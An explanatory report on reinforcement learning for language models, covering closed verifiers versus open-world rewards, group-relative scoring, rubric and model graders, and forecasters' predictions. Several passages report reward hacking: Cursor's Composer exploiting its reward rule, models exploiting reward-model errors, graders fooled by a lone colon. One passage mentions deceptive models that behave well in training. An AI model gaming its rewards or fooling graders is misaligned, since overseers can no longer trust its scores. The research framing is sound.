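# Is frontier reinforcement learning shifting from closed verifiers to open-world signals?

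## What separates a closed verifier from an open-world signal?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI developers use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, after those models have learned to predict text. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from tasks that software can grade automatically, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code with tests. Some people in the field expect the next advances to come from other sources of reward, such as a second model's opinion, users' behaviour, or the outcome of a project months later.

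A closed verifier is a check that developers set in advance and run inside the training sandbox, an isolated computer environment where the model's actions affect nothing outside. An open-world signal is a reward that depends on open-ended judgement or on events beyond the sandbox. A reward can meet just one of these two conditions and still count as open-world.

### The training loop

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and training-data start-ups for the research institute Epoch AI, describe a training task as a prompt plus a grader. In one of their examples, the prompt tells the model to fix a bug in a code repository, and the grader runs the repository's tests. The RL environment consists of the tools, files and applications that the model can use while it works on the task.

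The model then makes several complete attempts, called rollouts. Language models generate text partly at random, so the attempts differ. One might patch the right function while another breaks something else. The grader gives each rollout a numerical score, the reward. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make successful rollouts more likely and the others less likely. The cycle repeats with the updated model and the next batch of tasks.

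Fresh rollouts can train a model better than old ones. Researchers call training data "on-policy" when it comes from the version of the model they are updating. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, compared a small model that kept learning from its own latest solutions with one that learned from solutions sampled at the start. The two did about equally well early on, but the model with fresh solutions later did clearly better, probably because the old solutions no longer resembled what the model trained on them would write.

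All this takes many attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the same company's report on its reasoning models, gives 32 questions per update, 16 rollouts per question and 10,400 updates for the experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. Toner points out in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that if people had to check every attempt, the model would get only as many attempts as the developer could pay for, and harder tasks would need more specialised graders. With automatic checking, the main limit is computing power.

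### Group-relative scoring

A raw reward is hard to interpret. A pass on an easy problem is unremarkable, while a pass on a very hard one deserves strong reinforcement. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the other rollouts at the same task. It also does away with the second network that an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs in order to estimate how good an attempt is. The formula is short:

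score = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards in the group are. Suppose two of a model's eight rollouts on a problem pass. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for each pass and 0.0625 for each failure. The average over all eight rollouts is 0.1875, and its square root, 0.433, is the standard deviation. A pass therefore scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and a failure scores (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.

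*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives this version of the calculation, which divides by the group size. Conventions vary, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the choice affects the estimate. Dividing by seven instead of eight would give +1.62 and −0.54 here, which changes the size of the update but not its direction.

If all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean. Every score is then zero (a small constant in the denominator prevents a division by zero), and the model learns nothing from the rewards. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model solves only some of the time. Several people who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

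Dividing by the standard deviation produces large scores on problems that nearly every rollout passes or nearly every rollout fails, because the standard deviation on those problems is small. In a group of eight rollouts, a lone pass scores +2.65 and a lone failure scores −2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts this effect among the method's biases.

In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same score. In a passing rollout, each token gets +1.73, including those in any mistaken steps. The update makes those tokens more likely, and a clipping rule limits large changes in their probability. A further penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy.

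This arithmetic works the same way wherever the reward comes from. *DeepSeekMath* used scores from a trained reward model, and DeepSeek used fixed rules for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A developer could in principle use a user's verdict or a sales figure. The difficulty is getting a group of attempts at the same task. Software can attempt one bug sixteen times in sixteen copies of a repository, but a customer will usually sit through only one attempt, and a company goes through each financial year once.

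### From human preferences to checkable answers

Before 2024, the best-known form of reinforcement learning for language models relied on people's preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank model outputs, trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and used its predictions as the reward for OpenAI's GPT-3. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. In September 2024 OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, which reasons at length before answering, and reported that its performance kept rising with more reinforcement learning. The announcement did not describe the rewards, but Barber and Denain write that they came from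 mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. That November, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, kept the set-up of human-feedback training but replaced the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. They named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, and acknowledged earlier work that had done the same for mathematics alone. They used the PPO algorithm and roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and precise instruction-following. They also tried adding a reward model's scores to the verified ones, which seemed to bring in more noise. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 and used group-relative scoring. During training, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. By 2026 *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement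 Learning* (2026) called RLVR the dominant approach to training reasoning models after their first phase of training, and *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) described it as a standard component of language-model training.

### Four questions instead of one

Closed verifiers and open-world signals can differ in four ways that need to be considered separately: who or what judges the attempt (a program, a model, a person or an event), whether the model acts in a sandbox or a live system, how long after the first action the reward arrives (the task's horizon), and whether someone fixed the criterion in advance. A single scale from closed to open fits this history badly. In 2022, human preference training already relied on open-ended judgement, but the model only wrote text, which a reward model scored.

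| Source of the reward | Who judges | Where the actions land | How late the reward comes | Criterion fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Program | Sandbox | Usually seconds or minutes | Yes |
| Rubric applied by a model | Model | Sandbox | Usually seconds or minutes | Yes |
| User keeps an edit | Person | Live product | Within about an hour | Partly |
| Laboratory measurement | Event | Physical laboratory | Hours to months | Usually |
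| A year's profit | Event | Live market | A year | Yes, as an accounting figure |

A unit test, which runs a piece of code and checks the result, is closed on all four counts. That makes it reliable but narrow. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests while some make better engineering trade-offs, and a test that records only pass or fail cannot distinguish them. A lifelike setting does not make the reward more open. Barber and Denain describe a simulated copy of the Airbnb website in which a model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city. The model never contacts a host, and a grader checks the final answer.

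A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted. The developer writes it, or has another model write it, before the rollout begins. During training, a language model grades each response by deciding which criteria it meets. As with a closed verifier, the response never leaves the sandbox and the reward arrives quickly. The only difference is in the judging, because a criterion such as "explains the risks clearly" has no mechanical test and the reward depends on the grader's opinion. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists known biases in such opinions, including a preference for longer answers. Even this difference is a matter of degree, since Wolfe observes that a rubric with a single criterion, which a program can check, is simply RLVR.

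The case of the user who keeps an edit comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI model called Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe giving customers new versions of Composer, converting their reactions into rewards, and updating the model as often as every five hours. Most feedback comes within an hour of a suggested edit. They train on real use instead of in a sandbox because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. The last column is marked "partly" because Cursor's engineers write the rule that converts reactions into rewards, but they have changed it at least twice after Composer learned to exploit it, and users judge edits by their own unwritten standards.

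Laboratory measurements are almost the reverse. Toner gives the example of testing whether a certain reaction pathway can produce a certain substance. The question has a definite answer, but someone has to run the experiment to get it. The criterion can therefore be sharper than anything in a rubric, while the judge, the place and the delay are all open. A rubric in a sandbox and a chemical assay both count as open-world signals under the definition above, but they have very little in common as engineering problems.

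In a thought experiment, an agent runs a business and is judged by the year's profit. Accounting rules settle in advance how to calculate profit, so in that respect it is as fixed as a test result. It is still a difficult signal to use, because the developer waits twelve months for one number, by which time a newer model has probably replaced the one that earned it, and the number also depends on competitors, interest rates and luck.

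A laboratory that replaces half of its unit tests with rubrics makes a large shift towards open-world signals on the question of who judges, but none on where the actions land or how late the reward comes. The opposite change is also possible. A company could let an agent make bookings on live websites and have a program check for a confirmation number, so that the agent acts in the open world while the judge stays closed. Because developers can mix rewards within one training run, as DeepSeek did for R1, a shift on any of the four questions may be a matter of proportion.

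Wider use of model graders would be a return to the practice of 2022 in terms of who judges, but only a partial one, because a rubric contains explicit criteria, whereas a reward model trained on human rankings learns preferences that, in Wolfe's account, nobody has spelled out.

The distinction matters for safety as well as for forecasting. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the reward "decides the direction of RL optimization". It determines which behaviour training reinforces, including any reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Some theories of deceptive AI, which concern models that behave well in training to protect their own aims, emphasise rewards for long-horizon outcomes, on the grounds that such rewards favour planning far ahead. If those theories are right, a change in how late the reward comes would matter more than a change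 in who gives it.

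## What do laboratory staff, researchers and forecasters expect?

People who speak publicly about the next stage of reinforcement learning tend to hold one or more of three views. Some expect developers to keep using closed verifiers on a growing range of tasks and to rely on transfer, meaning that a model also improves at tasks it did not train on. Some expect models to judge work that no program can check. Others think models must learn from real-world experiments, customers and months-long projects. OpenAI's chief scientist endorses parts of all three views.

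Most of these speakers have money or reputation at stake. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have reason to say their present methods will suffice, while the founders of new companies have reason to tell investors that those methods will not. People on both sides rarely support their claims with measurements.

### More checked tasks, and transfer to the rest

In spring 2025 Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, wrote that the outlook depended on where software can grade answers to hard problems beyond mathematics and code, and on how much training on such problems improves a model at everything else. She thought at least one of these had to turn out favourably for AI to keep advancing quickly. She guessed that developers would find automatic grading for some more fields, covering a small share of what people want from AI, and that skills would then transfer well enough for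 much smaller hand-made datasets to cover the rest, though these could still require hundreds or thousands of examples per field. She did not know whether one dataset could cover something as broad as managing an online business, or whether developers would need separate ones for booking flights and scheduling meetings.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects reinforcement learning (RL) on some tasks to transfer widely to others. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compared RL with the earlier history of text prediction. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of text, mostly fan fiction as he remembered it, and did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2, trained on a broad range of web text, began to generalise. In his account, RL also started narrowly, with mathematics competitions, then added code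 and is now spreading to many other tasks. He said Anthropic builds RL environments to get the model to generalise, not to teach it every skill separately, and that longer training brings the company steady gains across a wide variety of tasks.

Amodei gave a 90 per cent chance of reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He attributed part of the remaining doubt to wars and corporate turmoil. His one fundamental doubt, which he called small, was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He was almost certain there was a path even for these, because he already saw "substantial generalization" to them from verifiable tasks, though he gave no figures for it. Patel objected that people get better at both kinds of work, so an emphasis on verification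 suggests that the models do not really generalise. Amodei answered that if models did fall short, they would still master the verifiable tasks and carry many of the gains over to the others, but would not fully cover them.

Four months later Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), called this the laboratories' big research bet and set out his doubts. Computer use is easy to verify, since a program can check whether an order went through, yet models have improved at it much more slowly than at coding. One reason he gives is that training needs many attempts at the same task, and Amazon would detect and block a thousand bots at the same checkout. A task therefore has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable, which rules out tasks that can't be repeated in this way, such as winning an election or building a business.

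Patel also cites Amodei's remark that models trained on short stretches of text may do worse with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that short tasks do not prepare a model for long ones, but concedes that he may be reading too much into it. The remark is weak evidence for this, because Amodei was discussing how much text a model can hold in memory, which he regards as an engineering problem.

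Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar distinction in November 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He expects AI to do best on tasks that a model can practise, meaning it can start again, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each one. The researcher Jason Wei calls a similar idea the verifier's law. If Karpathy is right, new environments will directly help only with tasks that allow such practice, and progress on other tasks will depend on transfer.

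Models also need environments for practice, and building them takes a lot of human work. David Li, who co-founded the start-up Induction Labs, complained in IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (November 2026) that the industry relies "too heavily on humans" for this. His company lets a model explore a computer terminal and generate its own training experience. The company claims that this method reaches a set of situations up to five times as diverse as a fixed strategy does. If the method works, it would reduce the human work needed, but the model would still be training in a simulated terminal.

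### Models that judge the work

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in a podcast interview in spring 2026 that he definitely expected medicine, law and finance, where programs cannot easily check the work, to see gains like those in mathematics and code (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*). He argued that tasks that are hard to evaluate have much in common with tasks that take a long time, and called the two difficulties together "the next frontier". A mathematics problem may have a clear criterion of success, but if it takes a year to solve, that criterion cannot guide the model's work on the first day. The model has to judge whether unfinished work is any good, which is an open-ended question even in mathematics.

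He also reported "very encouraging signs" that OpenAI can scale reinforcement learning in more general domains. Unlike much of what he said, this claim is about present work, but he gave no field, test or score to support it. He said researchers have to teach models to evaluate partial progress, and he thinks text prediction already gives a model some idea of what a good unfinished product looks like. He did not say what would supply the reward. It could be a model grader, and press reports have described a "universal verifier" of this kind at OpenAI.

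A year earlier, Toner had pointed out that a developer can ask a model to evaluate just about anything, but that nothing guarantees the verdict will reflect what the developer cares about. She did not think a grader must be able to do the task itself. By her own account, she is a terrible designer but can still tell a professional logo from an amateur one, and managers often assess work they could not have done. She thought developers could only find out whether model grading suits a given field by trying it.

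*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, relies on a procedure called iterated distillation and amplification. The developer uses extra computing power to get better answers from a model than it would normally give, trains the model to produce such answers directly, and repeats the cycle. The amplifying step often needs some way to tell which answers are better, which is why the procedure has worked best on mathematics and code. In a passage that Toner quotes, the scenario assumes that its models have become good enough at verifying "more subjective things", such as the quality of a work product, for the procedure to improve them at many tasks. The forecast timetable therefore depends on the models' judgement as well as on computing power.

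Model grading was already in use by late 2026. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University on 20 November, Lambert (2026) said that modern RL environments rely heavily on model graders for domains without verifiable answers. Nathan Lambert is the first author of the Tülu 3 paper and now directs Trillium Labs. His one-line summary of the field doesn't include the share of training that the graders account for. It is consistent with his June 2025 post *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, on his blog Interconnects, where he wrote that he saw a clearer path from verifiable rewards back to human preferences than onward to harder verifiable domains. Part of his reason was that even in coding, the choice among working solutions is a matter of taste.

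### Learning from experiments, users and long projects

The same 2025 post by Lambert separates three approaches that people often confuse. Developers can scale RLVR with more data and more domains. They can extend reinforcement learning to "sparser" domains, such as science and robotics, where feedback takes hours or days. Or they can attempt continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing with use after release. Lambert expected developers to keep scaling RLVR and, as a result, to release models more often, which would only look like continual learning.

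Lambert was mildly pessimistic about domains with sparser rewards. Training at that time used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer in mathematics and code, and the tasks under discussion would need 1 million to 100 million. When such a long attempt gets only one reward at the end, it is harder to detect any bad steps that training reinforces. Harder real-world tasks also allow fewer of the repeated attempts that training needs. Lambert did not accept existing long-running products as counterexamples. OpenAI had said that it trained Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, with the methods it used for o1, but he inferred that this training improved the individual steps and that prompting then linked them.

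Training attempts, or rollouts, have since become longer. In his November 2026 talk, Lambert showed Microsoft AI's figures for a million rollouts from one day of a production run. He does not count Microsoft AI among the frontier developers. The median software-engineering rollout took 93 minutes and 249 turns, and the median web-research rollout took 51 minutes. Developers now run rollouts of this length in bulk, which removes part of his earlier objection. The figures are little evidence about tasks whose results take days to arrive.

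Pachocki said in his spring interview that a model meant to do medical research needs to learn about the real world, perhaps by conducting experiments and learning from the results. He did not claim that OpenAI trains models this way. He saw no conflict between this need and the simple algorithms that the company has been scaling.

David Silver and Richard Sutton want a much sharper break. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Their April 2025 paper, "Welcome to the Era of Experience", argues for rewards grounded in the world instead of in human opinion. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, they predicted that experience will become the main source of improvement and will far outpace the human data behind today's systems.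 The agents they propose would adapt to their surroundings over months or years.

Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea at Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised 1.1 billion dollars in April 2026 at a valuation of 5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, and took on six senior people in September, four of them from DeepMind. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* reports that Silver told WIRED that human data is like a fossil fuel, a shortcut that will run out, while systems that learn for themselves are like a renewable source.

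The funding reflects what investors believe, but no results have yet tested that belief. Silver's past work also supports open-world signals less than the name "era of experience" suggests. He worked on Go, chess and StarCraft, which have exact rules and a program that can determine the winner, so their rewards come from closed verifiers. His present plans rely on world models, internal simulations that let an agent predict the consequences of its actions. An agent could gain most of its experience inside these simulations.

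Sutton puts less trust in simulation. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, which they presented in autumn 2026 in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must always update its approximations from new experience. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton considers the phrase "continual learning" redundant because he thinks all learning is continual. Sequoia was a friendly host, as it is a venture capital firm and led Silver's funding round, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder.

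Jerry Tworek, who helped build the current method through his work on o1 at OpenAI, left the company in January 2026 and criticised the field in an interview days later, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek* (2026). He found it sad that all the laboratories do the same thing, and blamed a race to ship the best model every quarter, which he said makes researchers avoid risk. A year and a half earlier he had been certain that scaling reinforcement learning as far as possible would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. He no longer thought so, and named continual learning as perhaps one of the last large gaps. He too now has a company to promote, Core Automation (The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*). One of his concrete proposals is to train models on video games, where an agent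 has to live with the consequences of its actions, although games are still closed environments and usually have a built-in score.

Much of the apparent disagreement over whether continual learning is near comes from different definitions of the term. Pachocki told his interviewer that the excitement about continual learning confused him a little. He counts in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from the instructions and examples in front of it without changing its weights, as a form of continual learning. By that definition, OpenAI has been working on the problem since GPT-3, and reinforcement learning is a way to make models better at it. Amodei likewise told Patel that one route to learning on the job is to give models a longer context, and that most of the economic value may arrive without anything more. Lambert and Tworek use the term to mean learning that changes the weights.

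Patel argues that context alone is not enough, because the memory it needs keeps growing and whatever the model learned is lost unless it gets back into the weights. He estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users, and that the laboratory learns almost nothing from it. He envisages that by the end of 2027 an AI would work alongside someone for a week, then receive a thumbs up or down from that person. After a thumbs up, the developer would train the week's lessons into the base model. Improvement after release would then matter more than training before it, but RLVR would still be used to make a model competent enough to release.

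Feng writes in *Learning on the job* (2026) that a developer who trains models in real workflows no longer has to simulate the workplace, but has to extract useful updates from interactions that nobody can replay. Safety work also gets harder, because many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single, static base model, as Stephanie Chan pointed out in the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025). She thought that agents that keep learning might soon be widely deployed. Lambert did not want this to happen. In his 2025 post he compared such agents to social-media feeds, which already learn from users by trial and error, and thought that a far stronger system with access to private conversations would be borderline dangerous. He preferred models that remember past chats, or local ones that learn on the user's own device.

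Views also vary within the large companies. In November 2026, Tim Genewein, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, listed four pathways from AGI to superintelligence in *What comes after AGI?*: scaling models and data, technological paradigm shifts, better coordination between agents, and recursive self-improvement.

### Predictions with dates

Several of these speakers have committed themselves to a year or a month.

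| Who, and when | Prediction or goal | Due | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90 per cent of lines of code | Three to six months later | Met "at least at some places", by his account |
| OpenAI, late 2025 | A system with the abilities of a research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI says that it has one |
| Douglas, for 2026 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | End of 2026 | Due within weeks, with no agreed test |
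| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A model that never finishes training | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, February 2026 | A "good chance" that continual learning is solved | February 2027 to February 2028 | Not yet due |
| Patel, June 2026 | Models improve mainly through deployment | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| OpenAI, late 2025 | A fully automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |

The two predictions whose dates have clearly passed concern what models can do, and neither would show which rewards produced the ability. Coding is also the field where closed verifiers work best, so all three theses would predict progress there.

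It is harder to judge whether OpenAI has met its goal of building an AI research intern. Pachocki told his interviewer that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work alone and how specific its instructions must be. In September 2026 OpenAI announced, based on its own measurements, that it had reached the goal. It defined this as completing, under human direction, well-specified tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that agents working on their own had a success rate of 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13. Human direction could help agents complete longer tasks, but OpenAI still interpreted the goal generously in its September announcement.

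Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, made the prediction about continual learning that falls due at the end of 2026. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts it with the view that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck, which Patel put forward in June 2025 and Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist of OpenAI, later shared. If a long context counts as continual learning, Douglas can already claim partial success. If it means updating the weights from use, Cursor's products come closest. But Patel observes that every user's reactions teach Cursor's autocomplete model the same objective, and he has seen no system that learns different things from different users. In 2025 he could not see how models would learn on the job within the next few years, but he now pictures such learning as the main source of progress at the end of 2027.

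Kokotajlo said in mid-2025 that continual learning was his only serious disagreement with Patel. When a reader later took *AI 2027* to be predicting it by the end of 2025, a co-author replied on the AI Futures Project blog that the scenario places it in early 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland have otherwise pushed their dates back. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, from February 2026, gives their median forecasts for the full automation of coding as 2029 and the early 2030s, respectively. Agent-2, the scenario's continuously trained model, gets new weights every day. It trains largely on video games, coding challenges and research tasks, so the forecast could come true while most of a model's rewards still came from inside a sandbox.

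## Can a model's judgement replace a program that checks the answer?

Model graders can train a model on work that no program can check, such as short stories, health advice and free-text exam answers. Most published experiments use small open models. The gains tend to be larger when the grader has help that the trained model lacks, such as a reference answer. The longer a model trains against a grader, the more it learns to exploit the grader's mistakes.

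### The generation-verification gap

Recognising good work is often easier than producing it, as Toner's example of the logos suggests. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap, and the case for model graders depends on it.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) define and measure the gap by having a model write several answers to the same prompt and pick the one it ranks highest. An outside judge scores the quality of the answers.

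gap = average quality of the answer picked − average quality of a single answer

If the result is above zero, the model can select better work than it usually produces. The test used short fiction and two of Alibaba's open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model compared every pair of its own stories and chose the story with the most wins, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 served as the outside judge. Even choosing between two stories gave better results than writing one. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model.

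The gap can disappear when a grader lacks the knowledge that the task requires. A model that has never learned about a dangerous drug interaction will not detect that an answer omits it. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that judging a response without a reference answer is as hard as finding the first mistake in it. In some fields, even experts disagree about quality. Motwani and colleagues cite research in which expert raters of creative writing had an agreement score of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

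Even a gap that exists at the start of training may not last. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised a language model against the imitations. The scores the imitations gave kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then fell, because the language model had begun to exploit the imitations' errors. With larger imitations, the large model's scores rose higher before falling.

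Motwani and colleagues found a similar pattern when a language model scored stories against a fixed rubric. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. When they trained models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, scores on that criterion kept rising, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 training steps and then declined.

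### Grading against a reference answer

In the design closest to a closed verifier, the grader receives the question, the correct answer and the end of the model's response, and decides whether the two answers match. It has to recognise, for example, that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing, but it doesn't have to solve the problem itself.

A fixed rule often cannot check an answer. In the exam questions that Su and colleagues analysed, only 60.3 per cent of the mathematics problems had a single numerical answer that a rule could check, compared with 45.4 per cent of the questions drawn from many subjects.

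The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on two large sets of Chinese exam questions, which they translated into English. One set covered school mathematics. The other covered at least 48 subjects at college level, including medicine, law and economics, and the researchers removed the multiple-choice options from its questions. The baseline rule passed any response that contained the text of the reference answer. The alternative grader was another 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 160,000 judgements by the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

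Su and colleagues then used more training data. Before training, the model correctly answered 43.4 per cent of the mathematics questions and 15.0 per cent of the multi-subject questions.

| Training questions | Mathematics, fixed rule | Mathematics, model grader | Many subjects, fixed rule | Many subjects, model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2% | 63.4% | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 60,000 | 63.1% | 63.6% | 20.1% | 33.3% |
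| 100,000 | 51.7% | 65.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% |

With the fixed rule, more data eventually made the model worse, and on the multi-subject questions the model lost nearly all its gains. The experiment does not isolate the cause, but one plausible explanation is that the rule marks correct answers wrong when they are worded differently, so each additional batch reinforces the same error. A closed verifier is therefore not automatically the safer choice, because it can apply a precise rule that tests for the wrong thing.

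The reward can also reflect the grader's confidence, so that a probability of 0.8 that the answers match gives a reward of 0.8 instead of 1. With one training algorithm, this raised the multi-subject score from 27.3 to 31.2 per cent. It made little difference in mathematics, where the grader was probably almost always confident.

One weakness of these results is that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both marked the final test and supplied the judgements used to train the smaller grader. The model trained with that grader may partly have learned to produce answers that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepts, whether or not they are correct. Qwen's marks agreed almost perfectly with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which makes a large distortion less likely. In the version published at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2026, Su and colleagues report that the advantage also holds on seven benchmarks outside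 the training data.

A model that grades responses against a reference answer can still reward empty ones. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, reported that such graders sometimes accepted a single colon, or a phrase introducing a step-by-step solution with no solution after it. A model in training tries so many responses that it may well find one that fools the grader, and every update after that makes the empty response more likely.

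### Rubric rewards

When a task has no single correct answer, the grader can apply a rubric instead. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational testing, where they made examiners' unspoken standards explicit.

The usual formula comes from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from the data company Scale AI:

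r = (sum of weight × criterion met) ÷ (sum of weights)

"Criterion met" is 1 if the response satisfies the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so that rewards are comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

One of their rubrics, applied to two invented answers, shows how the formula can go wrong. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, should receive in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, the full deficit is 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting it quickly is risky, so the first dose should be about 150 mEq. The short invented answer gives the correct dose and explains why it is only a partial correction. The padded one sets out the whole calculation, discusses the patient's blood values, warns against correcting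 too fast, and then recommends 400 mEq. The weights below are those Gunjal and colleagues used in training: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
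| Explains why the correction is partial | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | 5.3 in total | 2.6 ÷ 5.3 = 0.49 | 4.3 ÷ 5.3 = 0.81 |

The padded answer scores much higher, even though it is wrong about the one thing the doctor asked. If these were the only two rollouts in a group, group-relative scoring would give the padded answer +1 and the short answer −1. The grader judged every criterion correctly. The fault lies in adding up the criteria, which lets several minor successes make up for a serious failure.

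Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by replacing this sum with a single score from 1 to 10, which the grader gives after reading the whole rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was the grader, and other OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers. The main baseline used the same grader without a rubric. At the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, they reported relative improvements over this baseline of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

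The HealthBench figure is larger but less reliable than the GPQA-Diamond one, because GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test. GPQA-Diamond has fixed answers, so the grader's preferences are unlikely to inflate that score.

A smaller experiment by Gunjal and colleagues helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

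| What the reward used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Grader's overall impression | 23.9% |
| Grader's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric and a reference answer each added about 8 points alone, and 12 together. Physicians' rubrics did no better than a model's when the model had a good answer to work from, which somebody still has to supply. Careful weighting seemed to matter little, since removing the importance labels in another test raised the score slightly, from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent.

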